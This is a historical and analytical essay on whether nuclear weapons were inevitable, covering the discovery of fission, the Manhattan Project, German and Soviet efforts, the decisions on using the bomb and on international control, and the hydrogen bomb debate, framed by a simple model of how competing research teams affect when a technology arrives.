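If r is 0.2, a team working alone needs five years on average. Two teams need 2.5 years, so removing one adds 2.5 years. Ten teams need six months, and removing one adds about three weeks.

| Teams | Average wait | Delay if one team, chosen at random, never starts | Delay if the winning team had not existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 20 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
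| 5 | 1 year | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 3 weeks | 7 months |

The figures in the last column are larger because most teams in a big field don't win. With ten teams, removing one has a 90% chance of making no difference to the date and a 10% chance of causing a delay of nearly seven months, for an average delay of three weeks. That average is the relevant figure for a scientist deciding whether to join, while the seven-month delay is the relevant one for a historian asking what would have happened without the actual winner.

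All this depends on the teams being independent. Suppose one leader has a rate of 0.2, while nine followers have a rate of only 0.01 each until the leader succeeds, after which they can copy it within months. The average wait is about 3.4 years with the leader and 11.1 years without it, a difference of more than seven and a half years. Removing one of ten equal teams adds only three weeks. Yet in both cases, ten teams end up with the same technology at about the same time. The number of companies with similar AI models therefore does not show how much any one of them mattered.

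A historian has to look at what the followers were doing before the leader succeeded to tell the cases apart. Followers who had already spent heavily on the same approach and had partial results were probably independent, while those who changed direction after the leader's announcement probably were not. Removing a team could also matter less than the table suggests, because its staff and money might go to the others, or because every team might be waiting for the same component, as inventors of the light bulb waited for better pumps.

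The philosopher William MacAskill uses a related method in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He judges the long-term importance of bringing something about by multiplying its significance (how good or bad it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it would not have come about anyway). Suppose a weapon lasts for 200 years and would have arrived five years later without a particular team. Its persistence is very high, but the team is responsible for only five of those years, or 2.5%. The vote on the supersonic airliner was highly contingent, because a handful of legislators could have reversed it, but the aircraft they might have saved would probably not have lasted.

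A low figure for contingency can understate how much a choice mattered if something irreversible happens during the delay. For example, if having the weapon early decides a war, the resulting borders and governments may last as long as the weapon does.

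## Would the atomic bomb have been built without the Second World War?

Germany invaded Poland less than nine months after two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. In *Scientists with a secret*, published in 1976, the historian Spencer Weart calls this an "extraordinary coincidence". The timing makes the effect of the war hard to separate from the effect of the physics, because governments learned that a bomb might be possible just as they gained an urgent reason to want one.

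### The discovery and the attempt to hide it

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. The discovery could have come much earlier. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out that Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year, but she had no proof and few people noticed. If someone had followed up her idea, governments might have known about fission for five years before the war.

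By 1939 a much longer delay was unlikely. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) thinks another laboratory would soon have made the discovery. He quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who claimed that Americans would have made it within a few weeks. Lawrence was arguing against scientific secrecy, so a short estimate helped his case, but groups in Berkeley and Paris were doing similar experiments.

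Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by 1935 he was urging British physicists to share dangerous results only among trusted laboratories. In January 1939 he tried again in New York, where Fermi, now at Columbia University, answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning him about bombs and saying that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came for eight weeks, and during that time Joliot's team published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

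The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wishes, and the group asked its journal to hold back their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that everyone keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but delay publication. Leading British physicists promised their support.

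Joliot refused. According to Weart, he believed in open science and doubted that an unprecedented pact would hold, especially since only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group seemed to be pressing for it. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and a mistaken news release had led its members to think the most important facts were already leaking in America. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

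Joliot's refusal passes the first two of the four tests of a real choice, because he had a definite proposal and full authority over his own papers. It does less well on the other two, because Hahn's discovery was public and a good German laboratory could have counted the neutrons itself. A pact would therefore probably have gained months rather than years.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American physicists set up their own censorship committee as France fell. Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on what became the plutonium route to a bomb. Ord reports that German physicists worked out the same idea by July, but the Soviets learned of it only from spies in 1943. Fermi also withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator. The Germans measured the absorption wrongly and relied on heavy water, which they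 never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists did publish an accurate figure, and the Germans apparently overlooked it.

### From a pound of uranium to a national project

In 1939 physicists who tried to estimate the size of a bomb calculated that it would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, found a much smaller figure by assuming nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, but a bomb that relied on them would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that about a pound would be enough. The true figure for a bare sphere is around a hundred times larger, so their error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was. *Revisiting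 the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still calls the analysis fundamentally sound.

The two physicists had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb. They argued that no shelter would be effective against it and that the best reply was to threaten to use another. Since separating the uranium would take months, starting once Germany was known to have a bomb would be too late. They also warned that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

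A British government scientific committee, code-named MAUD, reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). It expected a £5 million plant to produce material for three bombs a month, with the first ready by the end of 1943. The American uranium plants eventually cost more than 40 times as much. The committee added that the work would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon.

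In the United States, the 1939 letter from Einstein and Szilard had led to a committee under Lyman Briggs, which achieved little. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* presents the argument that without the letter there would have been no nuclear weapons, or none by mid-1945. Wellerstein gives the letter much less weight, because by early 1941 the committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Briggs filed the British MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded and told Lawrence about the results himself. Wellerstein thinks that without this British push, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready in the summer of 1945. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, however, Americans had been in touch with the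 MAUD committee since autumn 1940, so Oliphant may not have been indispensable.

Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The US Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, but to come back before starting production. An American review in November confirmed that a bomb was feasible. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and on 19 January 1942 Roosevelt sent the review back to Bush with a handwritten "OK". He approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that no single decision created the project and that Roosevelt's approval of the plants was almost inevitable by then.

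The months from July 1941 to January 1942 are therefore a better candidate for a critical juncture than the final approval. Roosevelt could realistically have left uranium at a low priority, because that was existing policy and he had the authority to continue it. A short delay could also have had lasting effects. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered by November 1945 even without atomic bombs. Historians dispute this, but if it is roughly right, a project running six months later would have produced its first bomb after the war ended.

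### Ideas and money

Ord puts the cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about nine days of American war spending. All but about $15 million was spent after September 1942. The workforce peaked at around 125,000 in June 1944, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project in total. The uranium-235 separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of the money, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 20%. Scientific research, including all of Los Alamos, took only 8%, but that understates its importance, because no amount of money could quickly produce more first-rate physicists.

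| Obstacle | What overcoming it required | Programmes it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons | An idea | The United States for two years; Germany apparently never got there |
| Spacing lumps of uranium through a reactor's moderator | An idea | The Soviet Union until 1943; Germany until February 1945 |
| Measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs | A careful experiment | Britain and Germany |
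| Squeezing plutonium fast enough with explosives | Rare experts and a large laboratory | The United States, until 1945 |
| Separating uranium-235 | Money, labour and electricity | Every programme |
| Winning high priority from a government | A convincing case and a reason for urgency | Every programme |

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all began programmes, which is good evidence that the basic idea did not depend on any one person. But they did not all solve the problems in the table at the same time. Even the Americans needed the British to tell them about fast neutrons. A missing idea could delay a programme by years, and a country that had the idea still had to pay for the factories.

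### Why Germany did not try

The German army started a uranium project in September 1939 and gave it up in early 1942, when the war was going badly and the army needed weapons it could use soon. A civilian research council continued the work on a small scale. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, concluded that an atomic bomb was not worth attempting and backed the V-2 rocket.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed 2026) gives the German uranium project's budget as about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, the V-2 cost about $800 million, which is less than the Manhattan Project, although Ord says the Germans spent more. Germany's economy was much smaller, however, so the burden was similar.

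Historians agree that the German state did not attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but they disagree about whether its scientists tried to build one. In a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, the historian Mark Walker says the answer depends on what "try" means. He says Germany did not make an enormous industrial effort, but the scientists did as much as possible with the materials available. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists did not work as hard as they could and never understood how a bomb would work. In this view, the German programme never started, so it cannot be said to have failed. British intelligence secretly recorded ten of the scientists after Hiroshima, including Werner Heisenberg, and the transcripts show remarkable ignorance about bombs.

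The decision of 1942 was less of a choice point than it seems, because by Popp and colleagues' estimate it was already too late when Speer had the authority to order a bomb. They think uranium bombs were out of Germany's reach, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 only if an aggressive project had begun by about mid-1940, with a small chance of success even then. To make that decision in 1940, Germany would also have needed the understanding in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which its scientists lacked.

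### A world without the war

Richard Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) is the best-known history of the subject, wrote that the bomb was latent in nature and that any nation might have learned to build it. Wellerstein's counterfactual, in which the United States has no bomb by August 1945, is compatible with this view because it concerns when the bomb would be built, not whether it would be. Popular accounts often confuse the two questions. Green Left's *We could have been nuke-free* (2019), a review of a book by Peter Watson, argues that the Manhattan Project need never have happened because Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb in 1942. Even if that is right, someone might still have built one later.

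"Without the war" could also mean several scenarios. If Hitler had never taken power, many of the best physicists would have stayed in Europe, and Germany, France or Britain might have led the field. Ord notes that half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 emigrated, and that 14 of the scientists who left soon after Hitler's rise had won or would win Nobel prizes. If Hitler had taken power but been deterred from going to war, the physicists would still have fled and governments would still have been afraid, so a secret race could have begun in peacetime.

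Without the war, money would have been the main obstacle. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, a commentator's essay, says Washington would have rejected such an expensive scheme had it not seemed useful against Germany. This is plausible for a programme as large as the one under way in 1943. But a state in less of a hurry could have skipped the uranium enrichment plants, and Joliot's team already wanted to build reactors for electricity. A natural-uranium reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt. A 100-megawatt reactor, small for a power station, would make 75 grams a day, enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb in 12 weeks.

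The builders would still have had to extract the plutonium and learn how to compress it. Britain needed nearly six years, from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and knew that a bomb was possible. The first country to build a bomb in peacetime would have had neither advantage. A reasonable guess is that, without the war, the first bomb would have been built in the 1950s, though the 1960s would not be surprising. It is much harder to imagine several industrial countries running reactors for half a century without any of them making a bomb.

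### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, but its programme was not independent, so the test is weaker evidence than it seems that others would have built the bomb anyway.

Soviet physicists realised that a bomb needed fast neutrons, and in 1940, after prominent names vanished from the journals, they guessed that the Americans were working on one. Then Germany invaded and the Soviet work lost priority. In 1943 the revived programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. By then spies had delivered a summary of the MAUD report, and in March 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test.

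Ord reports a common estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. Their second bomb, tested in 1951, supports this because it was their own design, lighter than the first and nearly twice as powerful. Uranium captured in Germany also brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, according to Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme.

The American example probably mattered more than the stolen designs. Before Hiroshima, every government had to risk a fortune without knowing whether a bomb would work. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin did not grasp the bomb's importance until the Americans used it. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had set up a committee with enormous powers under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the NKVD, which ran the Soviet police and labour camps. Without an American bomb, the Soviet delay would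 therefore have been much longer than two years. The speed of the Soviet success is much better evidence of how quickly a determined state could follow another than of how soon it would have built the first bomb.

### After the German threat had gone

Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project had lost its original reason, and one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos because of it. He had already been shaken to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up, and left on Christmas Eve.

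In 1985 Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues had given for staying on the Manhattan Project. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat himself chose to leave, but his departure had no visible effect on the date of the bomb, since between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the project.

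The work sped up instead. In *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, Makhijani (2025) argues that a decision in December 1944 to hurry the bomb into use closed off a future without nuclear weapons. He also notes that planners had dropped Germany as a target in May 1943. The fear of Germany could still have been real, because a country can build a bomb to deter one enemy and plan to use it on another. But dropping Germany as a target helps explain why the news from Strasbourg changed so little.

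Roosevelt could have stopped the project, but there is little sign that anyone close to him proposed it. The factories were nearly finished, Japan was still fighting, and officials expected Congress to ask what it had got for $2 billion. By then Moscow already knew about the plutonium route, but it had not yet received Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb. A halt might have kept the bomb out of the war and left Stalin less alarmed, which could have delayed nuclear weapons by several years. For the world to have stayed free of them, as Makhijani claims it could have, every other capable country would also have had to refrain from building them.

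### Whether to use it

In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race, and that Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years. A panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration and reported that it could not propose one likely to end the war. Szilard and 69 colleagues then signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan the full terms of surrender and a chance to accept them before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

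The two groups of scientists largely agreed on what the bomb could do. They disagreed about how Japanese leaders would react and how much weight to give the years after the war, and better physics could not have settled either question.

Truman could also have clarified the surrender terms, or waited to see the effect of the Soviet attack on Japan. Ord traces the demand for unconditional surrender to a slip by Roosevelt in January 1943, which would mean the bombing depended on an accident. Roosevelt did say the phrase had popped into his mind, but he had raised the policy with his military chiefs earlier that month, so it probably wasn't a slip.

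Groves later described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Those plans had strong momentum, and air forces had already killed hundreds of thousands of civilians with conventional bombs, including about 100,000 in one raid on Tokyo in March 1945. Still, the people in charge could change the plans. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the target list over Groves's objections. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, although another would soon be ready.

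The bombing of Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb* notes that historians still argue about whether the bombs were necessary. The Soviet invasion of Manchuria began on the day of the Nagasaki attack, so its effect on Japan's surrender is hard to separate from that of the bombs. Whatever ended the war, using the bomb on cities passes the four tests more clearly than building it does.

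### The attempt at control in 1946

Niels Bohr argued in 1944 that the Allies should tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, to prevent an arms race. Ord says Bohr convinced Roosevelt and Churchill then blocked the idea, but this overstates Roosevelt's support. In September 1944, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr watched. Telling the Soviets would have revealed little, since their spies were already reporting on the project, though neither leader knew the extent of the spying.

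In March 1946, a group under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, made a more detailed proposal, with Oppenheimer doing much of the thinking. They argued that inspectors alone could not reliably stop a state from diverting material, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning well before it could build bombs.

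The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto for violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out controls. On 30 December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union, whose first reactor had started up five days earlier.

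The historian Martin Sherwin attributed much of the failure to agree on international control to choices made during the war, when Roosevelt preferred an Anglo-American monopoly to Bohr's approach. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that by 1946 neither government was willing to take the risks that agreement required. Holloway's research in Soviet sources makes an early deal seem even less likely, because Stalin was determined to end the American monopoly and deeply opposed to foreigners running plants on Soviet soil.

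Baruch's terms made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse, but gentler ones would probably have failed too. American leaders could have made a better offer, but they couldn't make Stalin accept it. The best case for a missed opportunity is therefore 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. Even then, Stalin would have had to trust a promise from governments that had hidden the project from him for years.

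### The five questions

- Whether the bomb came at all depended least on particular people. Uranium can sustain a chain reaction, several countries saw the military use within months, and reactors built for other reasons would have kept bringing the option back.
- The date depended heavily on the war. Fear of Germany, the British report of 1941 and a wartime budget probably brought the bomb forward by a decade or so, though the uncertainty on that figure is large.
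- The United States came first because it combined refugee scientists and British ideas with an enormous industry that nobody was bombing. Without the war or the refugees, a European country could have won.
- Physics allowed more than one form. The Americans completed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb within weeks of each other, using different materials and different means of detonation. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* carries the claim that centrifuges would have produced a uranium bomb by spring 1944. That is far too confident, since the wartime designs ran into serious trouble, but small teams did make centrifuges work after the war, and they needed much less energy than the methods used at Oak Ridge.
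- Use was the most open question of the five. A few officials could have delayed the attacks or chosen other targets in the summer of 1945. Control needed the consent of two suspicious governments, and by 1946 neither trusted the other enough to give it.

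## Could the hydrogen bomb have been avoided?

The first Soviet atomic test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that it would take four or five years, but few politicians remembered this, and the August 1949 test shocked them. Officials mostly proposed producing more uranium, more bombs and better ways to deliver them. But a small group of physicists and politicians wanted to build the superbomb as fast as possible.

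By October 1949 the idea of a hydrogen bomb was seven years old. The physicist Edward Teller had spent most of the last year of the Second World War on it at Los Alamos, and research had continued slowly since. That month he, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez began lobbying for a crash programme. Their main allies were Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work, and McMahon chaired the congressional committee that oversaw it.

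People argued about whether to build the hydrogen bomb before the government decided, so that decision is a better test of whether governments can refuse a weapon than the wartime decision to build the fission bomb. Galison and Bernstein (1989) point out in *In Any Light* that almost no scientist challenged the development of the fission bomb before Germany's defeat.

### The advice against building it

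The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, who met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Even so, all eight members present opposed an all-out effort.

Some of their reasons were technical. No experiment short of a full test could show whether a design worked. But they objected mainly because the bomb's power had no natural upper limit and nobody could use such a weapon without killing a vast number of civilians. The majority wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide".

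They also doubted that it had much military value. The area an explosion destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area, and few targets are that large. Lee DuBridge, a committee member (later Nixon's science adviser), estimated that about thirty fission bombs would be as effective as one superbomb against any realistic target. The superbomb would use the fissile material of four fission bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. It would therefore replace thirty bombs but use resources that could have made eight. After allowing for the extra time and effort, he estimated that it was only two or three times as efficient.

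Senator McMahon rejected the moral argument and asked Truman how one superbomb that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. This is a hard question for anyone who supported fission bombs, and the committee wanted more of them, including small ones for the battlefield. It also backed a test of the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently. DuBridge answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, that was no reason to make it worse.

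The members disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the superbomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could finish the weapon without testing it and other countries would probably detect the test.

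Galison and Bernstein find weaknesses in both positions. The members had supported slow research on the superbomb since early 1947, and they never explained why a Soviet fission bomb should turn them against it. Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, which implies that the United States would need a superbomb if the Soviets had one. Yet they also wrote that American fission bombs were enough to retaliate with.

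The commissioners split three to two. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, sent Truman all their views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). He, the physicist Henry Smyth and a third commissioner opposed building the weapon for the time being. Smyth added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

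### Seven minutes

Truman wanted to decide before the public joined the debate. A senator had mentioned the superbomb on television, and when a newspaper picked up the story in mid-November, Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss the bomb in public.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found that secrecy had hidden basic facts even from people whose advice the government wanted. George Kennan, who led the State Department's planning staff, never knew how many fission bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, so he was badly placed to judge whether it needed a more powerful one.

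Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, the defence secretary Louis Johnson, and Dean Acheson, now secretary of state. Their first meeting went so badly that Acheson negotiated with the other two separately. He also consulted Oppenheimer, and wondered afterwards how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that their argument made sense to him.

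The three men took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, and Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice."

The commissioners had answered Truman's question in November, when they told him that the Soviets could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. That answer could not settle the matter, because Oppenheimer's committee had accepted that the Soviets might succeed and had argued that the United States could deter them anyway. Truman needed to know how much worse off the country would be if it came second, and there is no sign that anyone discussed this in those seven minutes.

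Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable by the time of the meeting. The superbomb had seemed doomed in December, when three of the five commissioners, Oppenheimer's committee and many leading physicists opposed it. Over the next few weeks the Joint Chiefs and Congress pressed harder for it, and two of the three opposing commissioners wavered. Truman had leaned towards the bomb for some time, so its opponents may never have been as close to winning as they seemed.

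The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in a 1961 study, subtitled "How to Decide Without Actually Choosing", that Truman had settled as little as possible. Truman ordered work to continue to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and he ordered a review of American strategy. He left open how fast the work should go and whether to produce the weapon. The decision gave each side of the debate something it wanted, and nobody had to weigh the superbomb against the alternatives.

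Schilling's account fits the January decision well. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to say explicitly that the decision on production would come later, but he dropped this to satisfy Johnson. Then Klaus Fuchs's confession to spying became public, and on 10 March, less than six weeks after postponing the decision on production, Truman secretly ordered preparations for it. Fear of what Fuchs had given away was a major reason for the order, which came before anyone knew how to make the bomb work.

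The public was less certain than Congress. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% supported building the bomb and 18% opposed it, but respondents were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% wanted to try, although most expected the attempt to fail.

### York's alternative worlds

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what might have happened if Truman had followed the majority's advice. He started from what the two countries had actually tested.

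On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons (10 megatons) of TNT. Mike was the size of a house, so no aircraft could carry it. Two weeks later the Americans tested King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb that Hans Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the superbomb. The Soviet test of August 1953 involved some fusion, but its explosion was probably smaller than King's, and the design could not be enlarged indefinitely. In March 1954 the Americans tested Bravo, a 15-megaton bomb that they could readily adapt for aircraft. The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb in November 1955, just over 20 months after Bravo.

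York then imagined that the United States renounced the superbomb in 1950 and that the Soviets ignored its example. The Americans would still have improved their fission bombs and would have had King by November 1952, so the Soviet test of August 1953 would at most have brought the Soviets level. But the Americans would have detected fusion in that test, and York assumed they would have started their own crash programme.

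Truman's programme took 33 months to get from his announcement to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached that stage in the spring of 1956. York thought the work might have gone faster, because the Americans would have learned something about fusion from the booster tests and would have had much better computers.

| Event | What happened | York's "most probable" world | York's "worst plausible" world |
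|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb with some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The two imaginary worlds differ only in the last row. York thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the Mike test, which showed them that a much better design existed and may have left clues to it in the fallout. In the worst plausible world, they would not have needed that help. Even then, they would have been ahead by five months at most, and it takes years to turn a first test into a large arsenal.

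York's comparison slightly understates the risk of restraint. The Soviets dropped their bomb of November 1955 from an aircraft, whereas the Americans did not test a device that an aircraft could carry until Bravo, 16 months after Mike. If the Americans had held back and later repeated both steps, the Soviets could have been the only country with a usable superbomb until the summer of 1957. But the Americans might have skipped the Mike step, since they already knew about the solid fuel that made Bravo practical.

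But the larger gap would have mattered less than it sounds. Later accounts put the Soviet bomb of 1955 at about 1.6 megatons, so by the two-thirds rule it would have destroyed a little over twice the area that King could. The United States also had far more nuclear weapons that year, about 2,400 to the Soviet Union's 200 by historians' estimates. A Soviet leader who attacked would have faced the same ruin with or without an American superbomb.

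York therefore concluded that restraint would have carried little risk. It might have kept the superbomb uninvented until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power, though he thought the chance of this was much less than even. Eisenhower's record supports York's caution. Fallout from the Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Amid the international protests that spring, Eisenhower seriously considered halting tests, but he gave up the idea in June 1954 because his military and atomic energy advisers opposed it. However, he might have found it easier to give up a weapon that did not yet exist.

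### An idea that nobody had in 1949

York's dates depend on how soon each side would have found a workable design, which nobody had when Truman made his decision. Teller's original plan was to use a fission bomb to heat deuterium until it began to fuse, and then to let the burning spread. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi calculated that the burning would probably die out. Adding tritium would help, but estimates of how much was needed kept rising. Gordon Dean, who now chaired the commission, warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 fission bombs.

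Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a design that used X-rays from the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel instead of mainly heating it. Most of the objections about cost and feasibility soon disappeared. The Mike device exploded three years and two days after Oppenheimer's committee signed its report, so the committee's five-year forecast was sound, although the design its members had in mind never worked.

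Oppenheimer supported the new approach. At the 1954 hearing on whether he was a security risk, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that the argument about what to do with it comes after the technical success. He had made a similar remark in 1945, that scientists cannot stop such things, but in 1949 he tried to stop the hydrogen bomb, which then looked clumsy and expensive as well as immoral. Once the technical objections were gone, the moral one was not enough to keep him or several of his colleagues in opposition. Bethe, who had refused to work on the weapon in early 1950, also joined, though the outbreak of the Korean War that June had already weakened his resistance.

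Bethe and Teller disagreed about whether someone else would have found the design. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it came from "a series of accidents" and from inspiration whose timing nobody could have predicted. Teller called it a natural outgrowth of earlier work. Each had a reason to say so, because Teller was accusing Los Alamos of delaying work on the bomb and Bethe was defending the laboratory.

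Their disagreement matters for York's argument, which requires the idea to have been easy enough for the Americans to find when they wanted it but hard enough to delay the Soviets. If Bethe was right, an American crash programme that began in 1953 might not have found the idea by 1956, and York's worst plausible world could have been worse. If Teller was right, the Americans would have caught up on schedule, but the Soviets would also have needed less help from the Mike test.

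### What the Soviet evidence adds

York and Bundy wrote before historians could see much of the Soviet side. Memoirs and archives have since shown that the Soviet programme was real and began early. In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the Soviet government set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb, partly because of reports from Fuchs. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon proposed the Layer Cake, the design that the Soviets tested in August 1953. The government formally ordered it built on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement hurried the order, but the work was already under way.

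In his *Memoirs*, published in 1990, Sakharov wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way. Holloway's study of Stalin supports this view. This rules out the hope that the United States could have stopped the Soviets by setting an example, which Oppenheimer seems to have held for a time. Alvarez recalled him saying over lunch that the Soviets would build the bomb only if the Americans did. York's argument is unaffected, because he assumed that the Soviets would ignore the example.

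Later evidence gives less support to his guess about fallout. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the Mike test, hoping to find traces of it, and that a chemist then poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, also said that the Soviets had learned nothing useful from Mike's debris. The stronger evidence is that in November 1953, a year after Mike, the Soviet leadership approved a larger version of the Layer Cake. It would hardly have done so if its physicists had known of the better design. They reached the idea of compression by radiation in the spring of 1954.

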